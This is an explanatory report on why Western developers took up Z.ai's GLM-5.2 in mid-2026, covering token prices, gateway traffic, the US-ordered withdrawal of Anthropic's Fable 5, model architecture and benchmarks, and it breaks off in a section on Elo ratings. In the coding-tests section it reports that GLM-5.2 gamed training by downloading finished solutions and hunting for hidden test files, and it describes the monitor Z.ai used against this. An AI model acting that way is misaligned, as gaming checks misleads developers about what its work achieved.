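# How Western developers took up GLM-5.2 alongside Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

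## Tokens, open weights and the market before June 2026

GLM-5.2 is a large language model for coding and other long tasks that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone may download it, and it costs a fraction of what the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI charge for their best models. This report examines why so many Western developers tried it that summer and how much of their work they moved to it.

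Chen and Soni, reporting for Reuters on 2 July 2026, gave two explanations current at the time. Businesses wanted relief from high and unpredictable AI bills, and US government curbs on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models had made relying only on American suppliers look risky. The curbs came only in June, after bills had been growing for months and American companies had already begun sending work to Chinese models.

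### How developers buy AI

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one. Developers who build software on a model usually pay by the token, at a list price per million that is higher for output tokens (the text the model writes) than for input tokens (the text it reads). In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to *GLM-5*, an article on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A developer who sent it 10,000 tokens of code and got 1,000 tokens back paid 5 cents for the input and 2.5 cents for the output.

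Such requests go through an API, the interface a program uses to send text to a model and the seller uses to count the tokens. For example, an email assistant can send each incoming message to Claude through Anthropic's API and receive a draft reply. People who use a chatbot's own website rarely see a token price, because they use a free version or pay a fixed monthly subscription.

Claude is a closed model. Customers can use it only through services that Anthropic controls or licenses, and they lose access if Anthropic withdraws it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. In *GLM-5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described one such release, Z.ai's model of February 2026, as a 1.51-terabyte download under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Running it took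 at least eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre processors, according to Hugging Face, so most users rent access instead, either from the developer or from a host, a separate company that runs the model on its own machines. Atlas Cloud, for instance, sells access to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A gateway gives developers access to many models and hosts through one interface, so they can switch models by changing a name in the request. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) counted more than 5 million developers and over 300 models from more than 60 providers on the gateway OpenRouter. Gateways also count the traffic, and most public figures on developers' choices come from OpenRouter or a rival, Vercel AI Gateway.

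A coding agent is a model that works on a software task over many steps. When a developer asks it to repair a failing test, it opens the relevant files, changes some lines, runs the test, reads the error message and tries again. The model only produces text, so a harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, carries out the commands and feeds the results back to it.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai

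Anthropic makes the Claude models, including the large, expensive Opus line and the cheaper Sonnet line. It grew very fast because of coding agents. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), in *31 June 2026*, reported that its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Evans put its revenue at a little over $30 billion, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts revenue before it pays the partners that run its models and OpenAI counts it after.

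Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Beijing government, *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*, 2026). It is far smaller than its American competitors. Its stock-market listing in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 raised $558 million and valued it at $7.1 billion. A few months later, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Z.ai has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, so American exporters need a licence to supply it.

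### From DeepSeek R1 to February 2026

Foreign interest in Chinese models first surged after DeepSeek launched its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) measured the surge in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a report for the American research institute RAND. They used the traffic-analysis company Similarweb's estimates of monthly visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services, covering April 2024 to August 2025. Visits to the Chinese sites rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025. The Chinese share of all visits rose from 3% to 13% over the same period, mostly because of DeepSeek.

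Much of that gain had disappeared by August 2025, when the Chinese share was down to about 6%, as visits to Chinese sites declined and visits to American ones kept growing. The gains were largest in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China, and the Chinese share after R1 had a weak negative correlation with income per head (r = −0.25). In the United States, the Chinese share rose from 0.4% in 2024 to 4.4% in 2025.

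The RAND study covers people who open a chatbot in a browser. It leaves out phone apps, copies of open-weight models on users' own machines, and API traffic. The missing API traffic matters most here, especially for Anthropic, which earned about 85% of its revenue through its API, against roughly 28% for OpenAI in 2024. Unlike companies that pay for API use, browser users have little reason to care about token prices. Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones through the API in July 2025, but about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. Wang and Siler-Evans therefore doubted that price explained the surge, and thought it more likely that R1 had come close enough in quality for people to try it.

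The most useful data on such companies comes from OpenRouter, and CNBC published it on 7 July 2026. Chinese models received 4.5% of the tokens that US companies sent through OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, and an average of 11% over the twelve months before February 2026. From 8 February 2026 the share was above 30% every week, and it reached 46% in one week. Quartz summarised CNBC's article, and Human Progress reprinted its opening, with the same numbers.

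The 4.5% and the 11% imply a share of roughly 15% between July 2025 and January 2026, so the share was already rising before it roughly doubled in February. CNBC's series runs into early July and includes GLM-5.2's first weeks, so the 46% peak may have come after the model's release. The share passed 30% four months before the release.

Two other reports gave larger figures, but their titles overstate what was measured. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* drew on Aubakirova and Midha's study, which found that Chinese open-weight models had grown from 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% during 2025. The study covers more than 100 trillion tokens, but all of them passed through OpenRouter, so "global usage" is too broad. Gülen's (2026) *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* covers late February, and its 61% is a share of only the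 ten most popular models' weekly tokens (5.3 trillion of 8.7 trillion). Those 5.3 trillion tokens were 44% of OpenRouter's total weekly traffic of about 12.1 trillion.

MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5, all new Chinese models, led the February ranking. Some of the traffic came from giveaways. The coding tool Kilo Code offered MiniMax M2.5 free for a week from 12 February, and another tool, Cline, ran a similar promotion. But the kind of work sent through OpenRouter had also changed in these models' favour. Programming grew from 11% of its tokens to more than half during 2025, and its chief operating officer, Chris Clark, described Chinese open-weight models as "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". By "agentic flows" he meant work that agents do over many steps.

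OpenRouter's customers are not typical of American business. The data company YipitData describes them as probably price-sensitive and quick to seek the best value per token. On Vercel's gateway, which carries traffic from finished applications, open-weight developers received 11% of tokens in April 2026, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). The four companies in that count (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) are all Chinese. In the same month, US companies on OpenRouter sent Chinese models about three times that share or more.

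### GLM-5 and GLM-5.1

Z.ai tested GLM-5 publicly before announcing it. On 6 February 2026, OpenRouter listed the model for free as "Pony Alpha", without naming its developer. It processed over 40 billion tokens on its first day, while users guessed at its origin. Five days later, Z.ai released it as GLM-5, at $1.00 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 cost five times as much for input and about eight times as much for output.

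GLM-5 was well received, with reservations. It became the highest-ranked open-weight model on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and came eleventh overall on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Z.ai reported that it solved 77.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, against 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, but Z.ai did not publish a comparison with the newer Opus 4.6. According to Hugging Face, early users found the model good at following instructions but less aware of the surrounding situation than Claude, and many questioned how Z.ai had run its benchmarks. Willison gave the model his usual test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle, and it drew the pelican very well but the bicycle poorly.

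Z.ai could not keep up with demand. Li and Cash (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* that the company was immediately raising the price of its coding plan, a subscription for use with coding agents, by at least 30% for new subscribers. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026) describes queues and slow responses even after the company added machines several times and limited sales of the plan. Even so, GLM-5 handled 780 billion tokens on OpenRouter in one week in late February, the third-highest total of any model.

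GLM-5.1 followed in April, and Z.ai designed it to work on a single task for up to eight hours. According to *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the model plans, acts, checks the interim result and then assesses whether its overall approach is working, and it may change course hundreds of times before it stops. Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.1*, describes the model as "overall aligned with Claude Opus 4.6".

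Outside tests partly confirmed that. On Arena's coding leaderboard, which is based on users' blind comparisons, GLM-5.1 scored 1,530 points, behind only two versions of Opus 4.6 at 1,542 and 1,548. On Artificial Analysis's broader index it scored 51, again the best of the open-weight models, against 53 for Opus 4.6 and 57 for both OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was weaker in science and mathematics than in code. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 86.2%, against 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

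Z.ai also charged more for it, raising the API price by about 40%, to $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, and roughly doubling the price of its coding plans. Chinese models in general remained behind the best American ones. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated the gap at about eight months, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

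### Why bills rose

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because they read the same material again and again. At each step the harness sends the model the task, the files it has opened and the results of everything it has done so far. If an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and adds 2,000 at every step, it reads about 3.5 million tokens over fifty steps. That input alone would cost about $17 at Opus 4.6's list price. Sellers discount text they have recently processed, which reduces the cost of rereading but doesn't eliminate it. For GLM-5.1, Z.ai charged $0.26 per million tokens of such text instead of $1.40.

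Vercel found that agents accounted for 59% of the tokens on its gateway in April 2026, double their share six months earlier. Some large companies had underestimated what agents would cost them. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that his company had in effect used up its annual AI budget in one quarter, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*.

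The average token also became more expensive in May. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that customers used 20% more tokens than in April and spent 43% more, or almost 20% more per token. Vercel attributes this mainly to faster growth in work that needed the most capable models than in other work, which can raise the average even if no seller raises its prices. Anthropic's share of tokens rose from 26% to 32%, and its share of spending from 61% to 65%.

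Some new models did cost more than the ones they replaced. Google priced Gemini 3.5 Flash above Gemini 3.0 Flash, and most customers stayed with the older version, which still had 90% of the Flash family's tokens at the end of May, compared with 7% for the newer one. According to YipitData, the average price per token on OpenRouter fell by about 15% between the start of the year and the end of March, as users moved to cheaper models. The May increase therefore describes Vercel's customers, not necessarily the whole market.

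Vercel's customers also took up a cheap model that same month. DeepSeek released its V4 family in April, according to InsiderLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Gets Real, and a Deprecation Trap to Dodge* (2026), although Vercel dates the release to May. The smaller version, V4 Flash, cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Lena Park, writing for the news site Forkast, compared the input price with the $5.00 OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, but its share of spending stayed near 1%.

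Token share and spend share can put different companies in the lead. Among coding agents on Vercel's gateway in May, DeepSeek had 49% of the tokens and 4% of the spending, while Anthropic had 28% of the tokens and 70% of the spending. Customers were using a very cheap model for bulk work and paying Anthropic more than before for the rest.

### Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with about 25 employees, sells an AI assistant that writes emails and manages calendars. Its Anthropic bill was its largest expense, exceeding its payroll. In June 2026 its chief executive, Flo Crivello, announced that the company had moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4. He told CNBC that the decision was "a matter of survival for the business" (Quartz, 2026).

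*Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, by the engineer Bruno Škvorc, says that in May and June Lindy moved "most" of the traffic it manages. Claude Sonnet still runs when a user selects it or a task needs a stronger model. On the routes that moved, costs fell by about 90%.

To find out whether customers would notice a change of model, Lindy first replayed real tasks through several candidates, including GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The same model scored differently on different hosts, perhaps because some ran compressed versions to save money. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best on these tasks, and Lindy's engineers then adjusted their prompts until its scores roughly matched those of the old set-up.

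An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, had passed the same sort of test but then failed with real users, one of whom said it was as if the assistant had had brain surgery overnight. So Lindy first gave DeepSeek to a small group, including its own staff, and watched for several weeks to see whether they used the product less. It raised DeepSeek's share gradually, and only while the results held up.

Lindy started switching from Claude to DeepSeek before GLM-5.2 existed and before Anthropic had withdrawn any model, so price was reason enough. The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek* notes that an American host runs the model in the United States, so Lindy didn't have to send its customers' mail to China. Crivello said he would return to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices.

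Others also compared the costs and stayed with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Jon Gordner, whose new company Comment.io makes a document editor for programmers and their agents, told NPR that a cheaper model was not worth two or three extra weeks of fixing its mistakes. He was also paying less than list price, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's monthly subscriptions included tokens at a steep discount. He did not expect the discount to last, and planned to look at Chinese models when it ended.

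## June 2026: Fable 5 is withdrawn and GLM-5.2 is released

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, which had been the strongest Claude model on general sale. Three days later, on 12 June, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off everywhere in response to a US export-control order. Twelve hours after that, Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to its subscribers.

### The order of 12 June

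Fable 5 was the first widely available model of the Mythos class, which Anthropic had at first considered too dangerous to release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). It came with safeguards against misuse, especially in cybersecurity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says that sensitive cybersecurity questions went to Opus 4.8 instead. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme. Both articles appeared on 9 June, so the launch date of 10 June in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* is a day late.

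The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

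CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not demand a general shutdown. Americans lost the model because Anthropic could not serve only them. A seller can block connections from abroad, but an internet address shows a user's rough location, not their nationality. Engineers from a dozen countries may share one company's account, and an application built on the API may pass on requests from customers Anthropic cannot identify. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to establish users' nationality.

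The government cited national security. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had received only spoken evidence of this. The public account of the government's reasoning therefore came largely from Anthropic, which disputed that reasoning.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, known software flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked broadly. Anthropic conceded that no developer could yet prevent every bypass, but argued that if the government recalled models over narrow ones, new releases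 would stop across the industry. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

### GLM-5.2's two release dates

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on WeChat on Saturday 13 June. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *智谱：GLM-5.2将面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) that Z.ai would open the model at 17:21 that day to every tier of its subscription, the GLM Coding Plan, and would release the API and the weights (the trained parameters) the next week.

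Z.ai published the weights on 16 June (NVIDIA, 2026) and opened the API at the same time. 凤凰网科技's *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the release to 17 June, probably because of the time difference.

For the first three days, only subscribers could use GLM-5.2, so developers who bought tokens through a gateway could not have replaced Fable 5 with it on the weekend of the order. By 17 June, OpenRouter listed the model from nine providers, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026).

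### Size, context and input

GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters belong to groups called experts, and a small router selects which experts process each token. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, the model has 78 layers, which process the text one after another. Each layer after the first three has 256 experts, from which the router selects eight per token, plus one more expert that processes every token. The model therefore uses only about 40 billion parameters per token, a little over 5% of the total. This reduces computation, but a machine running the model still has to store all the parameters.

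Z.ai gives two figures for that total. Its GitHub page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists 744 billion parameters, the same as for the two earlier models. *GLM-5.2-FP8*, its description of a compressed version, lists 753 billion, as do Willison and NVIDIA. The larger figure fits the download size Willison reports, since 753 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 1.51 terabytes.

Z.ai doesn't explain the difference on either page, but it may come from an extra layer that GLM-5.2 uses to draft several tokens ahead. The model then checks the draft in one pass, which is faster than writing one token at a time. The 75 layers with experts hold nearly all of the 744 billion parameters, just under 10 billion each, so leaving one more layer of that size out of the count would roughly account for the missing 9 billion.

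The largest change from GLM-5.1 is the context, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, which grew from 200,000 tokens to 1,048,576. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at every step would fill the old context after 90 steps and the new one after about 514. When the context is full, the harness has to shorten or discard earlier material, and the agent may lose track of a decision it made hours before. In one of Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.2 built a web and mobile application in a single run of 880,000 tokens, according to 凤凰网科技.

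GLM-5.2 accepts and produces only text, so it cannot process a screenshot of the web page it is building. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports that Claude Code tried to send the model images, and the session stopped working until he cleared the context by hand. Z.ai sells a separate model that accepts images, GLM-5V-Turbo, but has not published its weights.

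### How IndexShare makes long contexts cheaper

A language model interprets each token in context through a process called attention, in which every layer compares the token with earlier ones. If every layer compares each token with all the earlier ones, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work, so a million-token context would require a very large amount of computation.

GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 already reduced this cost with a method from DeepSeek. In each layer, a small component called an indexer quickly scores every earlier token for relevance and selects the 2,048 with the highest scores. The full attention calculation uses only those tokens. At the end of a million-token context, that is about one token in 500.

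The indexer still has to score every earlier token in every layer. Each score takes little compute, but the last token of a full context would need about 82 million of them across 78 layers. Much of that work is repetition. Raschka cites a study of IndexCache, a related method, in which neighbouring layers shared 70% to 100% of their selected tokens.

IndexShare removes most of the repetition:

1. One layer runs its indexer and selects 2,048 earlier tokens.
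2. The next three layers reuse that list without running indexers of their own.
3. Each of the four layers still carries out its own attention calculation on the selected tokens, so they can draw different information from them.
4. The following layer makes a new selection, and the pattern starts again.

This cuts the number of scores for that last token to a little over 20 million. Z.ai trained the model with the shared lists in place, on texts of 128,000 tokens, so that each indexer could adapt to the layers that depend on it.

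Z.ai reports that IndexShare reduces the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of one million tokens. Raschka warns against reading this as a 2.9-fold increase in speed. The model must also keep intermediate results for every earlier token in memory, and IndexShare doesn't reduce that memory use by the same factor. In the IndexCache study, a smaller model with a 200,000-token context kept a quarter of its indexers, and it read input up to 1.82 times as fast and wrote output up to 1.48 times as fast. The saving is smaller in short contexts, where indexers have less to score, so a developer who sends a few thousand tokens at a time gains little.

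Z.ai charged the same list price for GLM-5.2 as for GLM-5.1, despite the fivefold increase in context.

### What the MIT licence permits

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the licensed material if copies include the copyright notice and licence text. A company can run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, train it further on its own data or build it into a commercial product without asking or paying Z.ai. It can also host the model and sell access in competition with Z.ai. It does not have to publish its changes, and it gets no warranty.

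Z.ai advertised the licence as having "no regional limits", a pointed phrase in the week after an order based on nationality. The promise binds only Z.ai, so a government can still restrict who uses the model within its jurisdiction. Z.ai also did not release everything needed to recreate GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article in The Batch, lists the training data and the methods specific to this version as undisclosed.

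Z.ai cannot switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 that someone else has downloaded. This protects companies that run the model themselves from losing access, and largely protects those that rent it from a host, since they can change hosts. It does not protect users of Z.ai's own API or Coding Plan, who depend on Z.ai much as Fable 5 users depended on Anthropic.

### Did Z.ai time the release to the order?

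Z.ai very likely timed the release of GLM-5.2 as a reply to the order. According to Anthropic's statement, the order arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 exactly twelve hours later, at 5:21 pm in Beijing. This could be a coincidence, especially as Z.ai might have picked the time because 521 is Chinese internet slang for "I love you". But Z.ai's announcement also referred to moments when "some cutting-edge models suddenly become unavailable", as translated in GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026). It added that advanced AI should not be something that a few rules can take back at any time, according to *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026) by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元.

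Z.ai had nevertheless planned the release before it knew of the order. 新智元 reports that the company had begun testing GLM-5.2 with some Coding Plan subscribers about two days earlier, and quotes testers comparing it with GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus. The order came at 5:21 on Saturday morning, Beijing time, and by 14:30 the newspaper 每日经济新闻 was reporting Z.ai's plans. Z.ai could have written an announcement in those nine hours, but preparing the model would have taken longer. When the weights came out three days later, Z.ai had already adapted the model to processors from at least eight Chinese manufacturers, and outside groups had finished long tests of it.

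The order may have led Z.ai to open GLM-5.2 to subscribers earlier than planned. In February, Z.ai had put GLM-5 on OpenRouter under a false name five days before announcing it. The same interval from the start of the GLM-5.2 test would have ended about 16 June, when Z.ai released the weights and the API. Opening the model to subscribers on the Saturday, before either was ready, looks like an addition to that schedule. It is unclear whether Z.ai moved the date, or by how much.

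Lambert also found the Saturday release odd, since developers seldom launch models at weekends, but he suggested a different motive. He thought Z.ai seemed eager to exploit researchers' feeling that Anthropic was "anti open-science" because Fable 5 had "silent safeguards on AI researchers". He added that Chinese open-weight developers had been taking every such chance at easy marketing for a year or two.

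That grievance predated the order, and Fable 5 had annoyed other customers too. Anthropic acknowledges in its statement that many users found the safeguards too broad. It also says that it had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse, and that this had harmed its relations with them. However, Lambert was giving an impression, and the announcement's reference to models that suddenly disappear points more directly to the order. Z.ai could easily have had both audiences in mind.

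Investors saw an opportunity for Zhipu, and on 22 June its shares rose by as much as 42%, according to Tom's Hardware. Its market value passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion), roughly eighteen times its value when it listed in January. A day later Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, described the suspension as an opening for GLM-5.2 abroad.

### What developers could still use

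The order applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Every other Claude model, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout the suspension, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A developer who lost Fable 5 on Friday evening could return to the Claude model they had used on Monday, through the same account and at half the price. 新智元 wrote that products built on Fable 5 had stopped working, but it named none, and probably few teams had built much on a three-day-old model.

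Tom's Hardware called GLM-5.2 the most capable model that many users outside the United States could legally access, although its article reports tests in which Opus 4.8 did better. Z.ai made a narrower claim, that GLM-5.2 ranked first among the world's "available" models on Code Arena, a web development leaderboard. The qualifier was necessary because the withdrawn Fable 5 still ranked higher.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement, but the effect is much the same when a company holds back a new model because the government asks. The restriction on GPT-5.6 was milder for developers than the one on Fable 5, because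 they had to wait for a new model but did not lose one they were already using.

The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

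## How GLM-5.2 compared with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026

In June 2026, GLM-5.2 came close to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on many tests and beat one or both on a few. It was far behind them on some of the hardest coding tests. Fable 5 beat GLM-5.2 on almost every test that included both models.

Some commentators were more generous. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) credited GLM-5.2 with matching "the agentic capabilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8". The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called it "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". He placed it just below Opus 4.8 and about level with GPT-5.5. Sacks is a political figure and was giving an opinion, not reporting a test. Only weeks earlier,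 he had estimated that American developers led Chinese ones by six to nine months.

### Coding tests

Most of the coding scores in news reports came from a table in *GLM-5.2-FP8*, Z.ai's description of the model. Z.ai itself ran GLM-5.2 on four of the tests below. SWE-bench Pro tests whether an agent can fix faults and add features in real software projects. Terminal-Bench 2.1 covers command-line tasks, such as building a program from source. NL2Repo tests whether an agent can write a whole project from a description, and DeepSWE is a newer, harder test of changes to existing projects.

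Outside organisations ran the other three tests, which take longer. Proximal ran FrontierSWE, a set of open-ended projects that last from hours to tens of hours. The PostTrainBench team ran its own test, in which an agent tries to improve small language models by training them further. Abundant AI ran SWE-Marathon, which includes jobs as large as writing a compiler.

| Test | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
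|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 58.4 | 62.1 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.5 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| NL2Repo | 42.7 | 48.9 | 69.7 | 50.7 |
| DeepSWE | 18.0 | 46.2 | 58.0 | 70.0 |
| FrontierSWE | 30.5 | 74.4 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| PostTrainBench | 20.1 | 34.3 | 37.2 | 28.4 |
| SWE-Marathon | 1.0 | 13.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 |

GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on four of the seven tests and Opus 4.8 on none. FrontierSWE is the best evidence that GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as Opus 4.8, because an outside organisation ran it and the work resembles a real project. But on SWE-Marathon, another long test that outsiders ran, GLM-5.2 got half of Opus 4.8's score.

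Fable 5 is missing from the table. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* attributes this to the model's withdrawal. The omission makes GLM-5.2 look better, since Fable 5 ranked first on FrontierSWE. The website LLM Stats names GLM-5.2 as the FrontierSWE leader, but its *FrontierSWE* page lists only one model.

The four-point gap on Terminal-Bench is too small to mean much, because the choice of harness can move a score by more than that. Z.ai also ran GLM-5.2 in Claude Code without time limits, and it scored 82.7. That score appears in a row meant to show each model in its best harness, yet the same row lists Opus 4.8 at 78.9, six points below its score in the table above. Artificial Analysis got 78% for GLM-5.2 in its own run.

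GLM-5.2's lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro is also weak evidence that it is the better model, because models with similar scores on that test can differ widely on others. The older GLM-5.1 scored 58.4 on SWE-bench Pro, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 58.6, but it solved 18% of the tasks on DeepSWE, while GPT-5.5 solved 70%.

According to *Measuring frontier coding agents*, DeepSWE's task instructions are about half as long as SWE-bench Pro's, but a solution needs 5.5 times as much code, so the agent has to work out more for itself. The checks are handwritten to test what the software does rather than how the agent wrote it.

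DeepSWE's own leaderboard confirms the wider gap. In its 20 June update, Fable 5 scored 70% on 113 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 67% and GLM-5.2 scored 44% (DeepSWE, 2026). GLM-5.2's score was close to the 46.2% Z.ai had reported, so Z.ai did not inflate its result. GLM-5.2 was much better than GLM-5.1 but still solved about a third fewer tasks than GPT-5.5.

Z.ai also disclosed that GLM-5.2 had tried to cheat during training more often than GLM-5.1. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2 downloaded finished solutions from GitHub and searched for hidden test files. Z.ai added a filter that flagged suspicious commands and a second language model that checked whether each one was a shortcut. If it was, the system returned dummy data and let training continue.

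A model with this habit could also cheat on a benchmark. Z.ai cut off internet access for DeepSWE and screened for cheating on NL2Repo, but it mentions no such measure for SWE-bench Pro in its notes. The omission doesn't show that GLM-5.2 cheated, but it is another reason to give the SWE-bench Pro score less weight.

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* and Z.ai both report 34.3% for GLM-5.2 on PostTrainBench, but their scores for Opus 4.8 differ. Z.ai reports 37.2%, while the article reports 34.1%, which would put GLM-5.2 first. Neither source explains the difference. The article also reports just 30.7% for Fable 5, which is surprisingly low for the strongest model of the month. Fable 5's safeguards against some AI research, which Lambert mentioned, may have lowered its score, since the test consists of AI research.

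### Third, fourth or fifth on the same index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations covering coding, science, general knowledge and office work. *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a score of 51 for GLM-5.2 on version 4.1 of the index. Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GPT-5.5 scored 55, while the next-highest open-weight models, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both scored 44.

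GLM-5.1 had also scored 51 in April, but on an older version of the index. On version 4.1 it scored 40, 11 points below GLM-5.2. Fable 5 is also hard to compare with GLM-5.2, because Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 64.9 on 9 June, before version 4.1 replaced the older one. That was about five points more than GPT-5.5. If Fable 5 kept that lead over GPT-5.5 on version 4.1, it would have scored about 60.

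Reports ranked GLM-5.2 differently because they counted different models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* ranked it third among models "currently available", behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Next Web ranked it fourth overall, its place when Fable 5 is included. Other reports ranked it fifth, presumably because they also counted an older model or the same model at a second reasoning setting. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) called it the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. If the benchmark was this index, that was true only while Fable 5 was off the list.

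The overall index score also doesn't show how far GLM-5.2 trailed Fable 5 in factual knowledge. AA-Omniscience, one part of the index, adds points for right answers and subtracts points for wrong ones. GLM-5.2 answered 25% of the questions correctly and about 21% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest, for a score of 4. Fable 5 scored 40. Artificial Analysis has found that larger open-weight models tend to know more, and it took Fable 5's result as a sign that the model might be larger than Anthropic's earlier public ones.

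GLM-5.2 did better on problems that require reasoning. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, Z.ai reported 20.9% for both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.5 reached 27.1%. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, GLM-5.2 scored 99.2%, higher than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It was weaker on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, where Artificial Analysis measured 40% for GLM-5.2 and 53% for Fable 5.

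### What a ten-point Elo lead means

GLM-5.2's most widely reported win came on Design Arena, a website where people compare designs made by AI. A user enters a request, four models each produce a design, and the user picks the better of two at a time without knowing which model made which. According to Design Arena's *Methodology*, the site turns these votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess.

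Each model receives a strength, *s*, that best fits all the votes. The chance that model A beats model B is A's share of their combined strength, and the rating is 400 times the logarithm of the strength:

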